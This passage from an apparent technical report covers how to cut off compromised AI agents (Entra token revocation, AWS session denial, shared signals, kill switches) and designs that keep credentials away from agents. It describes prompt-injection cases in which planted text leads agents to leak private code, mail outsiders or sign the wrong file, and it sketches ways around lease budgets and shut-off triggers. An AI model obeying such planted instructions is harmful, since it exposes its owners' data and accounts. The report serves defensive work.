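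On AWS, the engineer denies all existing sessions of the agent's role, which takes a few minutes to work. Neither Microsoft nor AWS controls the payment company's key, so the engineer has to cancel it in that company's settings. By 10:35 only the Entra token still works.

A "disabled" label in the admin centre shows that Entra has recorded the change, but the email service may still accept the token. To check, the engineer could keep sending harmless requests with a test token, issued to the same agent before the shut-off, until the service refuses them. The service's logs should also show the attacker's requests failing. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, so many companies would struggle to check the logs this way.

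The attacker's access ends at 10:55, after 5 minutes to detect the compromise, 20 to decide on a response and 30 for enforcement. Enforcement isn't complete until the longest-lasting credential stops working, so cancelling the API key sooner would have protected the payment account but not ended the attack any earlier.

Each step in the response stops something different.

| Action | What it stops | What may keep working |
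|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | The agent, and anything the attacker runs inside it | Copied tokens and keys |
| Narrow the role | On AWS, the removed operations, even for credentials already issued | In Entra, permissions already written into a token |
| Disable the identity | New tokens | Tokens already issued |
| Revoke a refresh token | Renewal of access | Access tokens already issued |
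| Replace a secret and delete the old one | New logins with the old secret | Tokens obtained with it earlier |

Stopping the process may be enough if an attacker has only misled the agent with planted text and copied nothing. At 10:25 the engineer often can't know whether the attacker copied anything, so they should assume that the attacker has every credential the agent could read.

### Ending a Microsoft token early

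Microsoft decides who gets access mainly when Entra issues or refreshes an access token. At that point it applies conditional access policies, which are if-then rules such as "refuse tokens to any agent at high risk". The service that receives the token usually checks its signature and expiry time without contacting Entra again, so disabling the account afterwards does not immediately end the agent's access.

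Microsoft says access tokens last one hour by default. Agents' tokens seem to vary more. Compass Security saw one expire after about ten minutes, while a sample token for an autonomous agent in Microsoft's documentation expires about eight hours after it is issued. The sample isn't a stated default, but it gives companies a good reason to check the expiry times on their own agents' tokens.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) can end a token before it expires. When an administrator disables an account, changes its password or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra notifies the services that support CAE, and they reject tokens issued earlier. Microsoft warns that the notice can take up to 15 minutes to reach them, although they enforce rules about network addresses instantly. Because CAE tokens can be ended early, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours.

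The longer lifetime is risky because it depends on the notice arriving. If the notice arrives, an attacker loses access within minutes instead of an hour. If the attacker does nothing that triggers a notice, a stolen token could work for more than a day.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports tests of CAE by the security company ERNW. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, and it tested users' tokens, so the times are at best a rough guide for agents.

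The bigger problem was that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported CAE. Azure's storage service and its vault for secrets showed no sign of support, and an intruder would probably want access to both. A program also has to request a CAE token, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, which CAE can't revoke.

Support for software accounts is narrower still. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph after someone disables or deletes the account or Microsoft rates it as high risk. It excludes managed identities and doesn't mention agent identities. Microsoft's guide for agents adds only that some resources support CAE. Until a company has tested its own agents, it should assume that a stolen agent token will work until it expires.

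### Gaps in the rules for agents

Conditional access can still stop an agent from getting its next token, but one rule may not cover every way the agent signs in. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* provides three templates. One blocks agents acting under their own identities, another blocks agents' user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents that act for them. A rule for an agent identity doesn't cover that agent's user account. It also doesn't apply when the agent acts on behalf of an employee, because Entra then issues the token in the employee's name.

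These rules don't affect an agent that uses an API key, because it never requests a token from Entra. In the invoice example, the payment account would have stayed accessible even with these rules in place.

Risk-based rules depend on Microsoft detecting unusual behavior. Microsoft builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags changes, such as a spike in sign-ins or attempts to reach unfamiliar resources. All of these detections run offline, so detection could take longer than the other two delays combined. An administrator who spots the problem first can mark the agent as compromised, which sets its risk to high and triggers any rule that blocks high-risk agents.

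That rule has to be in place beforehand. Microsoft warns that without it, a flagged agent can keep its access indefinitely, because the flag only adds the agent to a report.

### How AWS denies existing sessions

AWS looks up a role's current permissions each time someone uses its credentials. A company can therefore change what a stolen credential allows without recalling it. This matters because, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, the credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours.

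AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that ends all of a role's sessions. It attaches a policy to the role that refuses every request if the credential's issue time is earlier than a cutoff. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds after the administrator presses the button, to catch sessions that begin while the policy is spreading. If the administrator presses it at time R, a credential issued at time t works afterwards only if

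t > R + 30 seconds.

The rule that lets healthy agents recover can also let an attacker back in. An attacker who still controls the invoice agent's machine can request a new credential a minute later, and the policy won't apply to that credential. The engineer avoided this by stopping the process first. When that isn't possible, a policy that denies the role all access, regardless of the credential's age, is safer but also blocks the agent.

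The button also affects every agent that shares the role. To block agents more selectively, a company can label each AWS session with a "source identity" when it begins. Nobody can change the label during the session, and it carries over if the holder switches to another role. A company whose own software starts the sessions could give each agent a different label and deny access only to the compromised one. It can also restrict which labels a role accepts, which makes it harder for an attacker to start a new session under an invented name.

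An AWS storage bucket can have its own policy that grants a role access directly, so removing permissions from the role may not end its access to the bucket. An explicit deny on the role blocks that access. Long-term keys belonging to an AWS user account have no issue time, so a policy that denies access based on issue time doesn't block them.

| | Microsoft Entra | AWS roles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual check on permissions | Written into the token when Entra issues it | Looked up on every request |
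| Lifetime of access | One hour by default, up to 28 hours with CAE | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
| Way to end it early | CAE, if the service and program support it | A policy that denies older sessions |
| Delay | Up to 15 minutes with CAE, otherwise until expiry | A few minutes |
| Others affected | None, if the company disables one agent | Everyone using the role, unless sessions carry labels |

AWS's approach is better for stopping a credential thief because one policy covers every AWS service and doesn't depend on what the thief's software supports. Its weakness is that it also disrupts anything else using the same role, which is one more reason to give each agent its own.

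Many agents use both AWS and Entra, and disabling access in one may not end it in the other. AWS explains that when people sign in through an outside identity provider, changing their account at the provider doesn't end sessions they have already started. An administrator who disables someone's Entra account may therefore leave their AWS session running for hours.

### Passing the warning to other services

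The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one service to warn another about an account or session. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains it, approved the final version in September 2025. Until then, a service that accepted logins from an outside provider had no standard way to learn about changes after the login.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. The transmitter writes a short message that identifies the account and describes what happened. It can send the message at once, or the receiver can collect it at intervals, which adds a delay. The account can belong to a person or to software, so the standard can cover agents.

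A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), sets out the kinds of message. These include notices that a session has ended, that someone has changed or revoked a credential, and that an account's risk level has changed between low, medium and high. Microsoft bases CAE on this standard.

The Drift case shows how such messages might help. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens about eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce ones. If Salesloft had warned every connected service at the first revocation that Drift's stored tokens might be compromised, Google and the others could have acted sooner. But Salesloft would first have had to realise how much the attackers had taken, and a messaging standard cannot detect that.

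The framework doesn't require a receiver to cut anyone off. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each pair of organisations decide how to respond to a message, from treating it as background information to enforcing it automatically. A company whose supplier says it "supports shared signals" should ask what the supplier does when a message arrives and how long that takes.

Adoption is also incomplete. Companies first tested products against the final standards in October 2025, according to OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A profile meant to make those products work together more reliably was due for a vote in September 2026, but OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the working group sent it back for changes. Insinuator notes that outside companies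 still can't connect their services directly to Microsoft's CAE because Microsoft offers no public interface for it.

### Promises of a kill switch

Several vendors now sell a single control that stops an agent everywhere. eSecurity Planet's *Orchid Security Launches AI Readiness Controls to Detect Identity Drift* (2026), a September press release, advertises "orchestrated kill switches at the application layer". If Orchid's product blocks agents inside each application, it might cut off access that an identity provider can't, such as access through the invoice agent's API key. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* promises "immediate universal logout" and token revocation across agent sessions, using shared signals.

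These are descriptions of what the products should do. ERNW's tests of CAE are much closer to evidence of performance, because the testers held a token, triggered an event and timed how long the token kept working. A buyer should ask Orchid or Okta for the same measurement in the buyer's own applications, with a token copied to another machine. "Immediate" could refer to when the product sends its command, but the attacker keeps access until the application carries it out.

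*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November survey of 214 leaders in which two out of three couldn't cut off an agent in one step and would have to use several controls. Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a one-step shut-off. Naming owners may not be the cause, since a well-organised company would probably do both.

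A one-step control isn't necessarily faster than five steps that a script runs in order. It also can't stop agents nobody has listed. Six in ten of the leaders who were confident they could list all their agents had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year.

### What the 41% figure means

How much a company should spend on a faster shut-off depends on how often it will need one. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. The article's summary does not identify the survey, its sample or the question respondents were asked.

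Those details could greatly change the meaning. "Led to" might cover an attacker who stole an agent's token, an employee who pasted secrets into a chat window, or an agent that deleted the wrong file with no attacker involved. Revoking credentials would mainly help with the first. A company with 500 agents and one minor incident would also count the same as a company whose only agent leaked its customer records.

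The survey Zorz describes had 214 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way if they were a random sample. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than the risk that respondents with a recent incident were more eager to answer, or that respondents defined "incident" differently.

The 41% is reasonable evidence that incidents involving agents are no longer rare. It doesn't measure how likely a company is to be attacked next year, or show that a faster shut-off would have prevented any of the incidents.

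### Should the shut-off be automatic?

Automatic response is most justified when an attacker can do serious damage before anyone could read an alert, as in the 86-second theft that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed. SecurityBrief UK reports that a serious alert at Hugging Face should now page someone within minutes, but the responder still has to wake up, understand the alert and decide what to do.

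Deciding whether to disable an agent can be the slowest step in the response when nobody knows what the agent does. CrowdStrike, which sells identity security products, reports that teams investigating a software account often ask whether they can disable it without breaking production. Answering that question in advance for the most powerful agents would save time, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

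Cutting off an agent can interrupt work. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities can make existing agents fail, sometimes without a clear error. Disabling a shared blueprint stops many agents at once, and EntraDiff notes that disabling one in all tenants can break agents in other organisations. Restoring access can also take time. Microsoft says that after an administrator disables and re-enables a user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept the account again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

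False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the detector is good. Suppose a company has 500 agents and two compromises a year. Its detector catches 95% of compromises and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy agents each day. Over a year it would produce

500 × 0.001 × 365 ≈ 183 false alarms

and 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct ones, or about 96 false alarms for each real attack it catches. If each mistaken shut-off costs $500, the yearly cost is about $91,000. The automatic shut-off pays for itself only if acting before a person could saves more than about $48,000 per attack caught.

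These numbers are invented, but they show why one policy for all agents would be a mistake. An attacker who controls an agent that can reset passwords could easily do $48,000 of damage in 20 minutes. For an agent that only reads the canteen menu, the company would pay for outages and get almost no benefit.

Attackers could also trigger the shut-off deliberately. One signal Microsoft uses is a failed attempt to reach a forbidden resource. An attacker might plant text that sends a healthy agent after such a resource, so that the company's own defence takes it offline. Another signal is a sign-in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft considers risky, which means a single stolen employee account might raise the risk rating of an agent that hundreds of people use. Microsoft doesn't describe how much weight each signal carries, so it is hard to judge how easily this would work.

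The tool that cuts off agents needs powerful access itself. To end a role's sessions on AWS, it needs permission to write policies on that role, and an attacker who took over the tool could use the same permission to grant access instead of denying it. In Entra, an Agent ID Administrator can disable any agent but can also add credentials to blueprints. A company that buys one tool to disable everything could end up with a single identity that has a very large blast radius.

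A better design would give the tool only the power to stop agents. Microsoft comes fairly close with human sponsors. According to EntraDiff, a sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. An attacker with a sponsor's account could still cause an outage or change the agent's sponsors, but couldn't use those powers to read the agent's data.

### Smaller steps and human approval

NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that most controls can only allow or block an action, so teams allow actions that should need approval because blocking them would stop work. Microsoft's rules have this limitation for an agent using its own identity. Microsoft writes that blocking is the only available control because the agent can't answer a request for a second proof of identity as a person could.

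A company can still block only some of an agent's access. Conditional access applies to chosen resources, so a rule could refuse a suspicious invoice agent new tokens for the payroll system while leaving its access to email. On AWS, a policy could deny the agent's writes but allow reads. That would protect records from tampering, though an attacker could still copy them.

Ending existing AWS sessions is a good first step to automate. A healthy agent can log in again and continue, while someone who copied only its temporary credential is locked out. AWS warns that people using the role may lose unsaved work, and programs that store credentials may keep trying the revoked one until someone clears it. But a false alarm causes minutes of disruption, whereas disabling the agent would keep it off until an engineer investigates.

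Disabling a whole blueprint or blocking every agent in the company should usually need a person's approval. If the approver doesn't answer, the attacker keeps access, so the company should decide beforehand what the tool does in that case. For a payroll agent, the tool might suspend access at once and ask a person whether to restore it. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, it might page a second person and leave the agent running, because an outage could be worse than the theft.

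Preparation can also make enforcement faster. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assumes that the company put a deny-all policy in place before the emergency, and recommends automating nearly all the steps. Microsoft recommends first running its blocking rules in report-only mode, which records what they would have blocked. With a few weeks of those records, the company could replace the invented 0.1% false-alarm rate with its own.

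## Keeping credentials away from agents and lending access for one task

Even a well-prepared company needs a few minutes to notice an attack and cut off the agent. Three research proposals from autumn 2026 would limit what an attacker can use in that time. Vault-mediated execution keeps credentials out of the agent's reach, elastic least privilege lends access for short periods, and Agent Authenticator keeps the agent's keys in hardware.

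### A vault that uses the secret for the agent

In vault-mediated execution, the agent sends a request without a credential, and a separate component adds the credential as the request leaves. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how this works in Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI.

An administrator creates a "connector" for each outside service. The connector records the service's address, the secret, and where the secret goes in a request. The agent's code sees only the connector's identifier. When the code calls the service, software outside the agent's sandbox adds the secret, but only if the request is going to the recorded address.

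*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare, in which a small proxy program runs beside each agent and holds its keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't copy the keys. The proxy also limits how many requests the agent sends, where they go and how large they are.

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's vault on 27 September 2026 in two experiments, each with one connector. They ran 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. In one check, code that held no credential queried GitHub for the account it was using, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity, which showed that the vault had logged in on the code's behalf.

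Most of the other checks looked for the credential where an attacker might find it. It was not in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none had received the credential. The sandbox could not reach the cloud services that hand out machine credentials, the kind of service Unit 42's agent had used on Google's platform.

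All 16 checks gave the expected result, which is reasonable evidence that the vault works as Corvic describes under ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test redirected requests or a compromised destination, run a prompt-injection benchmark, or verify how the vault encrypts its secrets or separates customers from one another.

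One connector, for an economic data service called FRED run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, didn't work at all. The vault put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't get its data. A developer in a hurry might then paste the key into the agent's code, which the vault is meant to prevent.

### What a misled agent can still do

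A vault would not have prevented the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the attacker never needed to see the token. Reading a private repository and opening a public pull request both involve calls to GitHub, so the vault would have added the token to both calls.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for planted instructions fell from 25 to 12. For a connector with too many permissions, it fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, but the smaller drop for the connector makes sense because hiding a token doesn't narrow its permissions.

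The same problem can arise when one agent passes work to another, as with AgentCore's wildcard role. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent asked to summarise invoices forwards a planted payment instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential.

Narrower permissions help here. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) planted malicious instructions in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small open models each chose an action, and the test system sent the same request to the service under a broad token and under tokens limited to the task. Any difference in outcome therefore came from the token, not from chance variation in the model's choice.

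With the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited tokens, none did, and the service didn't refuse any permitted request. The models still chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, so the limits reduced harm without making the models harder to mislead. Tying a limited token to a cryptographic key didn't reduce harm further.

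The result of zero was almost guaranteed, because Hagverdiyev wrote a list of permitted actions for each task and the service refused everything else. Outside a test, somebody would have to write such a list for every new task. As the GitHub example showed, people often avoid this work by choosing a broad token.

### Lending access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026 to avoid both broad tokens and constant requests for approval. An agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most the agent can request without a policy change. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of access even if the owner would allow them.

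When a task needs more than the baseline permissions, the agent leases extra ones, drawing on a budget that refills over time. A credential issuer outside the agent automatically withdraws the extra permissions when the lease ends, the agent releases them early, or the budget runs out. The agent then returns to its baseline, even if an attacker controls it.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving more powerful permissions higher weights, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases. In the paper's example, an agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. The same rule would limit administrator access to just under seven minutes.

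The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the example, the ceiling forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of these three properties that the session already has, the cost per minute is

1/(1 − φ) × Σ h·w,

where the sum covers every borrowed permission, w is its weight, and h is a surcharge for repeated requests. The surcharge starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. With one of the three properties, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two it is 3. The third would make it infinite, so the issuer simply refuses the request.

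Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted text, so the multiplier is already 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would also let the agent publish data, which raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

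The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units. It then borrows write access for six minutes. Because it made another request recently, the surcharge on writing is about 1.22, and the rate is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute. The whole job uses about 93 units. If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

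Parkinson and colleagues propose a model but do not test its performance. Their example comes from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make the model's behaviour easy to see. Nobody yet knows whether a real agent would plan around these prices, though the earlier experiment with cost labels on tools suggests that agents would respond only partly.

### What happens when an attacker does the borrowing

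The paper's example continues with an attack in which the agent reads a planted issue containing instructions to collect and publish the developer's private code. The developer has 48 private repositories, and the agent has a full budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute.

The agent asks to read one private repository after another. Its budget use rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, by which time it has access to eight repositories and its budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer groups the remaining requests, so the developer gets one request for 22 private repositories during a job that was supposed to summarise issues. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

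The agent also tries twice to open a public pull request. The issuer refuses both times, even after the agent has lost its private access, because the session still counts as having accessed sensitive data. The ceiling therefore keeps the code from being published.

The budget gives less protection than the example suggests, because it deducts units for how long the agent holds a repository, not for how much it reads. Suppose the agent held each repository for only ten seconds, long enough to copy a small project, and then released it. Under the paper's formulas, it could read all 48 in eight minutes for about 160 units, and the developer would never receive a request. A minimum deduction for each loan would make this use more of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues leave the search for such attacks to future research.

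The ceiling works only if all the agent's access goes through the issuer and someone has correctly labelled which tools can send data out. Like Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, it can also block legitimate work that spans private and public projects. Starting a new session wouldn't help if it had to read the same private code, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

### How short a lease needs to be

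A small experiment shows why the timing of a lease can matter even when its permissions exactly fit the task. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2 7B, a small open model, to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the thread. After the model sent the reply, a planted delivery receipt contained a request to send another message to an outsider.

The second message went out in all nine runs in which permissions lasted until the task ended. In six of those runs, the agent had only the permissions the task required, but these included permission to send mail. When permission to send ended with the sending step, the second message did not go out in any of the three runs. The agent completed its normal work every time.

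This is a best case for leases because the researchers told the system exactly when each step ended, which a real system would have to work out for itself. They also tested only one mail task. Under elastic least privilege, a write lease can last 20 minutes. A well-behaved agent might release it after sending the reply, but a misled one could keep it and send the second message, unless the ceiling blocked the combination.

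### Keys that stay in the hardware

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed Agent Authenticator, which adapts passkeys for agents. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys for one website, and the private key usually stays in secure hardware. A person has to approve each use, for example with a fingerprint, so an agent working alone can't use an ordinary passkey.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a key in secure hardware for each service the agent uses. The owner then signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent can use, the actions it can take, when its permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval.

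When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. For actions that need approval, such as publishing a software package, the authenticator first sends a summary to the owner's phone.

The software that runs the agent, not the model, supplies the service's address, so a planted instruction can't make the agent log in to a fake site with a real key. The mandate also limits what the agent can pass to another agent, much as a shrinking scope does in *Bounded Agents*.

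Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements, but considers how it would have affected five past incidents. In one, the Nx "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The design would probably have helped there, because the agents' keys would not have been in files that the packages could read.

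Ganesan expects the mandate to contain the attack in the GitHub demonstration by limiting the agent to named repositories. As with a narrow token, this fails if the owner names both a private and a public repository, unless the mandate requires approval for the pull request.

The design also doesn't stop an attacker with administrator control of a developer's computer, who can't copy the key but could get the authenticator to sign requests. Other malicious programs on the same machine could try this too, because on most desktop systems the hardware can't reliably tell which program sent a request. Actions that need approval are better protected, as long as the owner reads the summary. That condition is significant because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command they were shown.

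Measurements of a related system support both the main benefit of keeping credentials away from agents, which is that agents can't leak them, and the main limit, which is that agents can still be tricked into misusing them. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) had agents sign documents and planted instructions in what the agents read. With the key in an ordinary file, the agents leaked it in 8 of 36 runs. With a hardware-style key store, there was no key file to leak. But when the key store was the only protection, planted instructions still got the agents to sign the wrong document in 16 of 72 runs.

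These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, and they left out a fourth model that resisted nearly every attack. They also ran the main tests on a software imitation of the hardware. Still, the results show that protecting a key doesn't ensure that the agent uses it properly.

Sambrook and Sovio then added several checks, and no attack succeeded in 144 runs. In the most important check, the operator records a digital fingerprint of the approved document before the agent starts, and the system refuses to sign anything else. This works only if the document already exists. If the task is to sign whatever in an inbox needs signing, a person has to approve each signature. When a language model took that person's place, it approved the wrong file in all 60 trials in which the attacker had given the file a plausible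 name.

### How the proposals compare

| | Vault-mediated execution | Elastic least privilege | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to theft | The agent never holds the secret | A stolen credential expires with its lease | The key can't leave the hardware |
| Breadth of access | Everything the connector's credential allows | The baseline, plus whatever the agent borrows below the ceiling | The services and actions in the mandate |
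| Duration | Until someone changes the connector or its credential | Minutes for borrowed access, permanent for the baseline | Until the mandate expires, or one task in the cloud |
| User effort | Set up each connector | Set the limits and answer grouped requests | Sign mandates and approve risky actions |
| Components to trust | The vault and its operator | The issuer, the labels and each service's own checks | The authenticator, the software running the agent, the hardware maker and the login provider |
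| Evidence so far | 16 checks of a working product | A short simulation | An informal analysis |

The proposals complement each other because they reduce different parts of the damage. A vault protects best against credential theft, and elastic least privilege best limits what a misled agent can reach. Agent Authenticator does some of both but requires more of the owner.

A company can already get much of the benefit of the two unbuilt designs. Storing a GitHub token in a vault would keep an attacker from copying it, but not from using the agent to publish private code. Limiting the token to reading one public repository would prevent that too.

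### The issuer as a target

All these designs move power from the agent to another component. An attacker who takes over that component could gain far more than one agent's access, as happened when attackers stole Salesloft customers' Drift tokens.

Suppose each of 20 agents has a 1% chance of having its credential stolen. If the company moves all 20 credentials into a vault, the expected number of stolen credentials falls only if the vault's chance of compromise is below 1%. A well-run vault should stay below that, since it doesn't process strangers' emails or run model-written code. But an attacker who breaks in may steal all 20 credentials at once.

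Kenney and colleagues accept that hosted platforms concentrate credentials, and cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for apps on its platform. They say platforms must prioritise narrow scopes, regular replacement of secrets, revocation and audits. This is good advice, but it mostly limits the damage after a break-in, and their tests didn't examine how well Corvic protects the stored secrets.

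Parkinson and colleagues assume that the issuer is trustworthy. They defend this assumption by arguing that the issuer would be small and precisely specified, so researchers could use formal verification to check that no sequence of requests exceeds the ceiling. This could catch programming mistakes that an attacker might exploit, but it would not help if the attacker stole the account of an administrator who sets the ceiling, a case the paper excludes.

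Ganesan's design has no central store of agent keys. Each key stays in the hardware of the machine or cloud environment where it was created, so an attacker would have to target them one at a time. However, the design relies on the company's login provider, and Ganesan excludes attacks that compromise that provider. Ganesan also concedes that the design depends on hardware and cloud companies to vouch for their devices. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) likewise says that hardware-based proofs move trust to the hardware vendor and to whoever verifies the proof.

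Another approach, proposed in the draft technical specification *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), is to divide the component's work between one part that decides whether an agent can have access and another that delivers the credential. This should make it harder to gain full control through a single break-in, although the delivery part would presumably still be a valuable target.

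*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) offers the most complete answer to the objection. In its protocol, a "custodian" stores the user's secrets in encrypted form and can't decrypt them alone. The agent proposes an operation, and the user reviews it and approves it with a passkey. The approval gives the custodian the key to decrypt the secrets and carry out the operation. Someone who copies the stored data without that key can't read the secrets.

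The custodian is still vulnerable while it is working because it has to decrypt the store to use one secret. An attacker who controls it at that moment can read the other secrets too. The researchers suggest running the custodian in hardware that protects its memory. Their test version added 0.76 milliseconds to each call, not counting the time a person needs to read and approve the request.

The researchers expect users to give a standing approval for frequent calls instead of approving each one. The custodian then keeps the key that opens the store until the approval expires. This gives an attacker more time to steal the key, so it brings back some of the risk that the encryption was meant to remove.
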